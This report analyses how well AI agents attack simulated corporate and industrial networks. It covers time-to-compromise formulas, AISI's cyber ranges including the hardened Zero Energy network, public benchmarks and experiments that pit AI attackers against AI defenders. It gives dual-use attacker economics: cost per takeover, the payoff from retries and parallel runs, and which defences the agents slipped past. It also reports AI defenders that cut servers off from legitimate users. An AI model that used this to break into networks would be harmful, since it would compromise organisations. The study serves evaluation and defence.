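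Suppose an agent has the human expert's 450 exploits and ability to exploit every known flaw. It needs 8 hours to use an existing exploit and 12 hours to make a new one, and it finds a new flaw in any given product every five days on average. The formula gives it 9.6 hours with 19 known flaws and 10.4 hours with 11. The eight patches that delayed the expert by almost a day delay the agent by about 45 minutes. Full patching still raises its time to three days, because it then has to find a new flaw. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed five-day search, so the value of patching against an agent depends mainly on how quickly it can find new flaws.

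### The race between attacker and responder

A simple formula gives the chance that an attacker beats the defenders' response. Let *A* be the attacker's average time to the goal and *D* the defenders' average time to evict the intruder, both measured from the start of the attack, so that *D* includes the time before anyone notices. If both times are exponential, the attacker succeeds at a rate of 1/*A* and the defenders at a rate of 1/*D*. The chance that the attacker finishes first is the attacker's share of the combined rate:

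P(attacker first) = (1/*A*) / (1/*A* + 1/*D*) = *D* / (*A* + *D*)

If the two averages are equal, each side wins half the time. To keep the attacker's chance to 10%, the defenders have to be nine times as fast as the attacker. The table below applies the formula to the CS60 machine, using McQueen's published times for the expert, the made-up agent's times and two invented response times.

| Known flaws on the machine | Expert, 3-day response | Expert, 8-hour response | Made-up agent, 3-day response | Made-up agent, 8-hour response |
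|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 51% | 10% | 88% | 45% |
| 11 | 44% | 8% | 87% | 44% |
| None | 12% | 2% | 50% | 10% |

Partial patching hardly affects the agent's chances. Complete patching or a fast response alone cuts them roughly in half, and doing both leaves the agent with one chance in ten. Some measures both delay the attacker and help the defender detect the attack. McQueen and colleagues suggest software that fools vulnerability scanners, so that attackers waste time on exploits that cannot work and set off alarms.

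The exponential assumption simplifies the calculation but fits a whole attack badly. An attack with several stages cannot finish in the first few minutes, because every stage takes some time, so its total time varies less than an exponential time with the same average. If an attack has *n* equal exponential stages, the attacker has to beat the defenders in every stage, and the chance of doing so is (*nD* / (*nD* + *A*))^*n*. If the attacker needs five times as long as the defenders on average, the simple formula gives the attacker a 17% chance, but an attack of the same average length with five stages succeeds only 3% of the time. If the attacker is five times faster than the defenders, the two formulas give 83% and 82%. Dividing an attack into stages therefore lowers the attacker's chance substantially only when the defenders are quick.

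An average time to compromise can also overstate the typical delay. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better than an exponential one did, and a Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first intrusion better. The log-normal and Pareto distributions both allow for a few extremely long times, which raise the average. Holm also found that the time to compromise got shorter with each successive intrusion on the same computer, whereas Jonsson and Olovsson had found breaches in the standard phase to be statistically alike.

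For a given average attack time, a wider spread of times favours the attacker. Suppose half of all attacks on a network take one day and the other half take 19, so the average is ten days. Against a response that takes one day on average, the simple formula gives the attacker a 9% chance, but the true figure is 18% because the one-day attacks often succeed. A security team that plans around the average would therefore underestimate its risk. The same caution applies to agents, since the fastest run on AISI's hardened network took about a third of the median time.

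Holm's data cover only detected intrusions, and they measure calendar time, including periods when nobody may have been attacking the computer. They therefore describe how often intrusions occur on ordinary computers better than how long a determined attacker needs to break into a chosen target.

### Old constants and thin evidence

McQueen and colleagues describe both the CS60 times and the link between skill and number of exploits as unvalidated. They also say they were incorrect to assume that exploits are spread evenly over flaws, since attackers are more likely to hold exploits for widely used software. Zieger and colleagues (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, found further mathematical and methodological faults and replaced the four skill levels with a continuous scale.

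The formula's constants are also dated. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report from Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attackers were using flaws a week before a patch existed. This measures something different from McQueen's 5.8 days, and it is probably biased towards the flaws that attackers found most attractive. Among 52 prominent flaws whose full history Qualys could trace, attackers had working exploits for half before the flaws were public. For flaws like those, the formula's distinction between known and new flaws no longer holds, because an organisation whose scanner finds no known flaws may already be under attack through one of them.

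Wrong constants can distort even the comparisons that Leversage and Byres intended their figures for. In the CS60 case, the same eight patches lengthen the expert's attack by 31% and the made-up agent's by 8%, so a firm that used the 2005 constants to compare those patches with a new alarm system might choose the wrong one. New measurements can replace the constants, but they have to come from the kind of attacker the firm expects to face.

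A more sophisticated model still needs values for its parameters. Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, drop the exponential assumption and much of the independence assumption. In their model, attacks of varying strength arrive at each machine, and the machine is compromised when one exceeds its defences. The frequency and strength of attacks can depend on how many neighbouring machines the attacker already holds. Segmentation therefore has a further effect that adding up stages misses, because an intruder can attack a machine with fewer neighbours from fewer places. But Da and colleagues leave finding realistic values for a real network to others. They also find that very well defended and very poorly defended networks are the easiest to analyse, and those in between the hardest. An organisation that has done little beyond ordinary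 hardening is probably somewhere in between.

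## Tests on weakly defended simulated networks

The time-to-compromise formulas require measurements of real agents, which are best taken first on a poorly hardened, unmonitored network. An agent that fails there is limited by its own abilities, so its failure on a better-defended network would be little evidence that the hardening works.

AISI's early tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. These are easy to mark, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that a typical challenge has few false leads and only a handful of machines, which are all visible to each other. An intruder in a company network has to explore, back out of dead ends, and use what it learned in one part of the network to get into another. AISI therefore began building whole simulated networks.

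### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network, so this is an assumed-compromise test. It has to complete 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that run from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI first estimated a human expert would need 14 hours, but gave 20 hours in later posts.

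The network's designers planted a chain of weaknesses, so a complete route always exists. The subnets provide some segmentation, but the designers left open every connection the route needs. The network therefore tests how well agents find and follow an open route, and cannot show how often segmentation would have closed it. It has no defenders or defensive tools, and agents face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

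Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The simulated network also contains ordinary IT systems, which affected the results.

AISI usually gives each run a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

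### Better models and longer runs

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22 of 32. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 to finish. The first 22 steps therefore take an expert about 16 minutes each on average and the last ten about 48, so the share of steps completed overstates the progress of an agent that stops early. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

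Longer runs helped every generation. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. The gain was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. An attacker with a larger budget can get this benefit without any skill.

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added about 6 more steps, the remaining 16 steps would take about 38 billion tokens and cost some $32,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because the later steps are harder. Yet within about two months of Opus 4.6's release, a better model completed the whole range on 100 million tokens. Defenders therefore can't rely on an attack remaining too expensive, because the next model may make it much cheaper.

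AISI found the same pattern on single tasks, where each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also reports that the average cost of a success is very high for short runs, because hardly any succeed. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go into runs that have already made an unrecoverable mistake. A sensible attacker would therefore abandon a run at some point and start again.

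AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An attacker who split 100 million tokens into five runs of 20 million would therefore have achieved no complete takeovers. The paper also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a test with a small budget cuts off the longest attacks first.

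Even 100 million tokens may be too few to find a model's limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at that budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off near the top.

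### The first complete takeovers

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the model did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and raised GPT-5.5's count to 3.

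| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Every model before April 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce a jump like this, because an agent completes the range only if it gets through all 32 steps. If the steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would be getting through each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 60% would need 98.4%. If hardening cut the weaker agent's chance at each step from 96.3% to 91.3%, it would finish only about 5% of its runs. Real agents can retry a failed step within a run, which reduces the effect of both improved reliability and hardening.

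By July 2026, two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing The Last Ones on average, with Sol scoring highest, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports a similar advance on a separate set of attacks that agents must carry out from start to finish, where the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

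### A public benchmark with lower scores

Outsiders cannot rerun AISI's tests because its ranges are private. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China built a public alternative, *AgentCyberRange*. One part tests whether an agent can break in from outside, using 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, 18 of them zero-days. The other part starts after entry, in eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 of those machines lie on an attack route. The rest are decoys, which make the networks more realistic, since most machines on a real network are no use to an intruder.

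Liu and colleagues tested six general-purpose coding agents, whereas earlier research often built specialist attack agents, such as Incalmo, around a model. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the tasks after entry. Opus 4.7, which came second on the web tasks, scored 14.6% there and 15.0% after entry, excluding 12 runs that stopped when the model refused.

These scores look low compared with those on The Last Ones, but the limits were tighter. Each run had a two-hour limit, and tasks after entry were also limited to 500 actions. Runs of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, lasted 111 minutes on average, so the time limit probably cut many of them off. Some of the networks also had defences, including anti-virus software, so the results are not a pure baseline.

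The web score of 16% also understates the danger to an organisation, because it measures the share of all flaws that the agent found, and an attacker needs only one that works. Some flaws only expose or alter data and don't give an intruder a foothold. But over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws, spread across 12 of the 15 applications.

### What stopped the other runs

On The Last Ones, nothing detects or removes an intruder, so when a run fell short, the agent had failed to find or carry out the next step within its budget. AISI notes that the step counts cannot show whether the agent lacked the skill for that step or lost its way in a long task. For example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

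The best defence depends on why agents fail. If one step is too difficult for them, making a few steps very hard is the best protection, but a more skilled model will get past it. If the task is too long for them, extra machines, false leads and detours will also help, until models learn to work reliably for longer.

In its first result on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so its failure showed almost nothing about how it would handle the industrial ones. The later version got through both.

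Liu and colleagues read failed runs and found weaknesses that an experienced human intruder would not have. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit, because they were poor at judging which ones mattered. After taking over a machine, they often failed to search it thoroughly for information that would get them into the next one. In one network, agents took control of an internal wiki but never found the login details stored there, so they missed the rest of the route.

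The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.5 failed to take over a particular machine in one run but succeeded in another run with a different approach, even though the machine's defences hadn't changed.

Not knowing the flaws explains only part of the failure. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which weaknesses the networks contained, its score after entry rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. It still failed at more than half of the tasks, even with the equivalent of a close to perfect vulnerability scan. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested agents on 1,148 simulated networks built from publicly known flaws, likewise found that the agents struggled to extend an attack beyond the first foothold. More information about the task raised their success rate, and larger networks made them take more actions.

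Segmentation probably contributed to some of these failures. Liu and colleagues limited which machines could reach which, so agents had to work through intermediate machines. But they did not run the same networks without those restrictions, and neither did AISI with The Last Ones, so the number of failed runs caused by segmentation is unknown.

A run that fails to take control of the network can still do serious damage. A run that ends at step 18 of The Last Ones leaves 14 steps unfinished, but an attacker who wants only one set of files may not need them.

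### Why three successes in ten is a high rate

An agent that fails on an unmonitored network can start again without being caught. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 30% success rate per run, the chance of at least one success is 83% over five runs and 96% over nine.

Ten test runs measure *p* only roughly. The last column of the table uses the usual 95% range for each result.

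| Complete runs in the test | Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds | Same chance, allowing for the small test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 67% | 12% to 98% |
| 3 of 10 | 83% | 29% to 99% |
| 6 of 10 | 99% | 78% to nearly 100% |

So AISI's results cannot show whether the first Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5. The later version's 6 in 10 is more conclusive, since even at the bottom of its range, an attacker with five runs would have a better than three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

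The formula also assumes that failures are due to chance, but some failures in Liu and colleagues' results were not. If GPT-5.5 had a 31.7% chance of solving each task after entry, three attempts would solve 68% of the tasks, but they solved 43.9%. The agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others never, and retrying doesn't help with tasks it can't do. The formula suits The Last Ones better, because the same model both failed and succeeded on that network.

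Cheap retries are worth little to an attacker whose model always gets stuck. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, costs an estimated $1.19 for a full-length run on AISI's ranges, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 attempts. But it made less progress on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, and more attempts won't help if it fails at the same step every time.

The cost per takeover is modest for a model that sometimes succeeds. Anthropic has indicated that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that price a full-length run would cost about $425, and at 3 successes in 10 each takeover would cost about $1,400. This is an overestimate, since a successful run can stop early, and it is still much less than most companies would lose if an intruder controlled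 their whole network.

An attacker who doesn't care which company they take over has no need to retry. Attacking ten similar companies once each would result in three takeovers on average, and each company would see only one attempt.

Each failed attempt on a live network may leave traces, which make later attempts harder if someone notices them. But a live network also keeps whatever the attempt changed, whereas Liu and colleagues reset their networks between runs. If a failed attempt leaves three machines under the attacker's control, the next one can start from there. An organisation that never notices the first attempt therefore faces worse odds than the formula gives.

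### What a novice can do with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested agents for RAND, an American research organisation, and found one model using the progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, they warn that an organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may be easier to attack the second time.

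The main question was whether people without security skills can now carry out attacks. In an earlier RAND study, participants had up to eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone, even among participants with some security background, solved the harder challenges.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They wrote simple instructions with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, for a total of less than $20.

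The earlier calculation with McQueen's formula assumed that a novice who rents a skilled agent gets an expert's speed. RAND's result supports that assumption for capture-the-flag challenges, but not yet for whole networks. The evidence is also limited because the researchers played the novices in the second study. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, which is plausible given how little they contributed. The two studies used different models in different ways, so they cannot show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting the model act on its own.

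## Tests on hardened networks without active defenders

AISI's December 2026 results come from Zero Energy, a range that, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted attack route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI built it to test whether a model can find and use a path through a company network whose designers had assessed the threats in advance and put the design through a security review.

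### How AISI built the network

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, worked with AISI on the range, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate directories, for corporate staff, network management, and research and development. A directory is the central record that a Windows network uses to decide who may log in and what they may do. Separate directories divide authority as segmentation divides traffic, so an intruder who becomes an administrator on the corporate side should gain no power over the research side.

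Staff log in through a single service, which lets the company apply strict checks in one place. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated workstation, so an everyday laptop holds no administrator's login for hostile software to steal. The network signs its internal traffic, which exposes tampering, or encrypts it, which also stops an intruder from reading it. The machines run endpoint protection, software that blocks hostile programs automatically. Zero Energy's design goes beyond the ordinary standard, Cyber Essentials, which requires neither separate directories nor protected internal traffic.

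The agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it and no internet access. AISI told them only their goal, administrative control of the research systems.

### What the models achieved

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 5 hours 18 minutes, about $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | – |
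| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven imply at least 76%. The newer model is faster and cheaper, but these results don't show that it is more reliable on this network.

The runs cost almost the same per hour: about $11 for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, $10 for the median GPT-6 Astra run and $9 for the fastest run. The newer model cost less overall because it finished sooner. An attacker's cost with these models therefore depends almost entirely on running time, and a defender who slows the attacker down adds little to it. A measure that held GPT-6.2 Astra up for another ten hours would add only about $110.

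An attacker in a hurry can also run several copies at once. Starting twelve together and stopping them all when the first one finishes would cost about $600 and take a little over five hours, if they performed as AISI's twelve runs did. The extra noise from twelve copies doesn't matter on a network that nobody is watching.

Some news coverage compared the five months it took to build the test with the five hours the fastest run took to pass it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how long skilled human attackers would need.

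### What stopped GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol, which had nearly finished The Last Ones on average, never solved a range with stronger defences and no planted route. This is the best evidence in the test that hardening has some effect.

The comparison is rough because the two ranges also differ in layout and goal, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. AISI also notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Astra results show how much the token budget can matter. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least six of the twelve would have counted as failures, and readers would have wrongly attributed those failures to the network's protections.

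Any protection the network gave against Sol was short-lived. OpenAI released Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. AISI had intended the range to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

How they solved it matters for hardening in general, because most routine measures work by removing the methods that every attacker knows. That pushes attackers into Jonsson and Olovsson's innovative phase, where successes are rare. AISI reports that both Astra models did original security research on the range, which it had not seen a model do on its earlier ranges. Within hours, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired the tools they needed.

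An attack can involve original research without using a zero-day. An attacker may find a new way to combine features that each work as their suppliers intended, which leaves no flaw in any single program for a supplier to fix. OpenAI lists novel attacks separately from zero-day exploits in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only the broad goal. AISI's result supports the rating on the second ground but does not settle whether the Astra models meet the first.

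### The error that let the agents in

AISI meant the agents to break into an outward-facing machine before they could reach anything behind it, but a misconfigured router in the range let them skip that step and reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins. According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that the agents in effect began from assumed compromise.

The Zero Energy agents still started from a weaker position than many real intruders. They had network connections but no login, and had to obtain their first one themselves. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's laptop usually also gets the receptionist's account and its access.

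The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in. An attacker's overall chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal from there. Zero Energy suggests that the chance of reaching the goal from inside is at least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra when nobody responds. If the outer defences let one attempt in ten through (an invented figure), the overall chance per attempt would be between 8% and 10%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success would then cost between about $1,700 and $2,200, compared with $168 for an agent that starts inside. Nearly all of this network's protection against such an agent would have to come from its outer boundary, the one part that the error kept out of the test.

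AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range, starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold. If agents succeed only from the foothold, that will show that controls on first access work. If they succeed from both starting points, the case for relying on prevention will be much weaker.

### How far the test reached segmentation

Routers and firewalls enforce segmentation by refusing connections, but the faulty router allowed connections that the design prohibited. On an attack graph, the error adds links that the designers thought they had removed, and an attacker can use them to bypass the outward-facing machines on every route that would otherwise begin there. If taking over one of those machines would have required a separate zero-day, the error probably also lowered *k*, the number of zero-days an attacker needs.

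The three directories were still separate, but the agents gained administrative control of the research directory, so dividing authority did not protect the most valuable part of the network. However, the agents could connect to internal servers from the start, so the result does not show that they could have moved from the corporate side into research if the router had kept the two apart. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about what effect internal firewalls would have.

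A government institute, a specialist security company and the national cyber authority all worked on this network or its design, but it still went into the test with a boundary that did not do what its designers thought it did. Reviewing a design does not catch errors made later, when the equipment is set up. Ordinary companies have smaller budgets and change their networks more often, so they probably have similar mistakes, and an agent that searches exhaustively is well placed to find them.

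A simulated network can also go wrong in ways that a real one would not, because engineers have to imitate physical equipment in software. One faulty router on one range shows that testing whether a firewall blocks what the plan says it blocks is a separate task from writing the plan, though a single case cannot establish how common such errors are.

### The defences that were missing or out of date

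AISI lists several other differences between the range and a real company. Some of them made the attack easier and some made it harder.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the agents' chances, compared with a real company |
|---|---|
| No security team or automated system responding to alerts | Raised them |
| A built-in Windows protection for stored login secrets switched off | Raised them, if the route relied on such secrets |
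| No fixes from September 2026 or later | Raised them, compared with a company that patches promptly |
| A narrow goal that stops short of stealing data or doing damage | Raised them |
| No real users to deceive or to make mistakes | Lowered them |
| No old or forgotten systems | Lowered them |
| A small network | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

AISI turned off the Windows protection because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. A hardening guide would tell an administrator to turn on this kind of protection, so the range was weaker in this respect than the network of a company that followed the guide.

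Zero Energy had gone at least ten weeks without an update when AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install fixes for serious vulnerabilities, and Microsoft publishes Windows fixes every month, so a real company with this network would almost certainly have failed the scheme's update requirement. The network's patching therefore fell short of the ordinary standard, although its design was stricter than that standard requires.

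The missing updates would have helped an ordinary attacker a great deal, because anyone can read about a flaw once the supplier has published the fix. The agents were offline and could not look up anything published after their training. To use a flaw that a supplier had fixed in October, an agent would have had to discover it for itself, as with a zero-day, though up-to-date machines would still have been immune to it. The result therefore does not show whether prompt updates would have blocked the agents' route or made no difference. Rerunning the same models on a fully updated copy of the network would settle this.

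The lack of cloud services also limits the result. AISI calls a network kept entirely on the company's own premises unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside providers for logins and much of their security software. These providers can watch for suspicious logins across many customers and fix their own services without waiting for customers to act. They also put part of a company's login system on the internet, where an attacker can reach it without first getting into the company's network.

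### Why the result cannot rank the defences

Both Astra models reached the goal with the central login service, the administrators' workstation, the protected traffic, the endpoint software and the separate directories all in place. Any one of these measures may still have closed several routes, leaving the agents to find another, or added hours to the median run.

To learn what each measure contributes, testers would have to remove the measures one at a time and compare the results. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs on each of five variants would cost about $10,000 in model usage at the median price. That is little compared with the cost of five months of specialist work, although rebuilding the range five times would add to it. Success rates would not help, because the agent already succeeded every time with all the measures in place. Testers would have to compare run times instead, and these varied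 so much that twelve runs per variant would be enough to detect only large differences.

Sol would be the better model for this experiment because it failed on the full network. If it began to succeed once the testers removed one measure, that would show the measure had helped stop it. Testing only the strongest model would miss this evidence.

### Two official readings of the same result

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' ability. The phrase does not refer to limits set by the network, such as a layout that puts a goal out of reach. AISI argues that the same models might get further with better software around them, more money to spend or a person steering the agent. It ran no tests of the models as assistants to human attackers.

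The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, warns against treating the result as proof about any hardened organisation.

AISI is judging what the models can do, and 23 successes in 23 completed Astra runs are strong evidence of that. The NCSC is judging how many organisations these agents could break into, and for that question the sample is a single network. Even if the agents could break into only one hardened network in twenty, a test on one random network would have a 5% chance of success, so one success cannot rule out a share that low at the usual confidence level. Testing the agents once on each of ten networks built by different teams would improve the estimate, while another hundred runs on Zero Energy would not.

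AISI's result is a lower limit on what the Astra models can do on a network like this one, starting from a privileged position with nobody watching. The limit does not apply to attacks on a company with a staffed security team, where the same agent might do much worse, or to models from other developers, which AISI has not yet tested on the range.

Part of the disagreement is about what "hardened" means. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack what it calls fully hardened targets, but the same model solved every completed run on Zero Energy. A network whose latest fixes date from August, and whose router lets strangers in, can be hardened by most companies' standards and still be well short of fully hardened.

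KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, its more demanding scheme for organisations that run essential services. That is reasonable, since an agent that can find its own way through Zero Energy should manage networks with known, unfixed flaws. The passage also implies that meeting those standards offers real protection, but that rests on other evidence. Cyber Essentials works mostly by preventing first access, which the router error left untested.

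For now, few people can run the models as AISI did. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work, and it offers a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller group of approved security users, whom it still monitors.

The NCSC also expects that defenders could probably detect attacks like these. Zero Energy's design gave its owners no chance to act on an alarm. The endpoint software could block a program by itself, but nobody was there to isolate an affected machine.

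## Experiments with active defenders

Zero Energy had no active defender. A defender who is present during an attack can harden the network before the attacker gets far, for example by changing passwords or closing connections, and can also respond by noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An organisation can harden its network at its own pace and correct its mistakes, but it has to respond before the attacker reaches the goal.

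Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, led three published experiments that put AI agents on both sides of an attack. The company built the software that ran the agents, and it supplies one of the defending models, alias2-mini, to governments and other customers. CYBER RANGES, which runs security exercises for armed forces and businesses, provided networks for two of the experiments, and its staff co-wrote both papers. Both companies gain if AI defenders look useful, although the papers also report clear failures by alias2-mini.

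### Closing a network in the first few minutes

In one set of tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.6, for an hour at a time on two simulated networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30. They scored it by how many flags (hidden pieces of text) it collected. They then repeated the attacks with defending agents in three arrangements.

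| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent administering all machines | 0 | 0 |

An attack graph would predict the result in the second row. On the small network, the defender secured one web server and the attacker came in through an identical server next to it. On the large network, one placement protected a database that was not on the attacker's route.

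When the defence covered every machine, the defending agents won by hardening them and had little need to respond to attacks. They finished their first round of changes within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker on an undefended network had needed 22 to 29 minutes to collect its first flag. The cheapest complete defence of the large network cost $1.31 in model usage. Alias2-mini, which collected no flags as an attacker, defended these networks as well as Opus did. Securing a network with the administrator's passwords seems to be much easier than breaking into an unfamiliar one.

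But the defenders stopped the attacks on the large network partly by making every server unreachable. One agent also locked itself out of the machine it was protecting. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not measure whether the servers still worked for legitimate users. A company has not been successfully defended if its customers can't reach its website, so the zeros in the table are a best-case result for the defence.

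### An enterprise network and a military one

The second set of tests used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES. One simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, which its designers present as a military intelligence scenario, simulates a hospital group and a government agency with about 15 machines in total. The defending agent started 30 minutes before the attacker and had full documentation and administrators' passwords. The attacker received only the addresses of the outward-facing machines.

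| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 found |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h, over several sessions | 16, some outside the planned 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

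Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that active defence cut attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise run against Opus, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the single-machine defences and the enterprise run against alias2-mini, which made no difference to the number of machines lost.

Even the 55% is generous, because the figure of 11 machines comes from the attacker's better undefended session. The other undefended session also ended with 6, because some workstations crashed. The Opus defender seems to have tripled the length of the attack, but the attacker had stolen the login secrets of every account in the company's directory after about four and a half hours, compared with 1 hour 44 minutes against alias2-mini. Measured at that step, the better defender delayed the attacker by nearly three hours, compared with eight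 when measured by session length.

That delay came mostly from hardening. The Opus defender changed the staff passwords in advance, which blocked the attacker's easiest route. It took about two hours to notice the attacker and never contained it. It had also left the default passwords on its own monitoring software, which the attacker took over and used against the defender.

On the military network, the Opus run is the clearest case of successful response in the three experiments. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker made no further progress in the remaining six hours. When Alias2-mini was the defender, it put its new firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. It also lost nothing, because the network's existing strong passwords and limits on repeated logins kept the attacker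 out. That makes this run close to a test of hardening alone.

### Twenty more runs on the same networks

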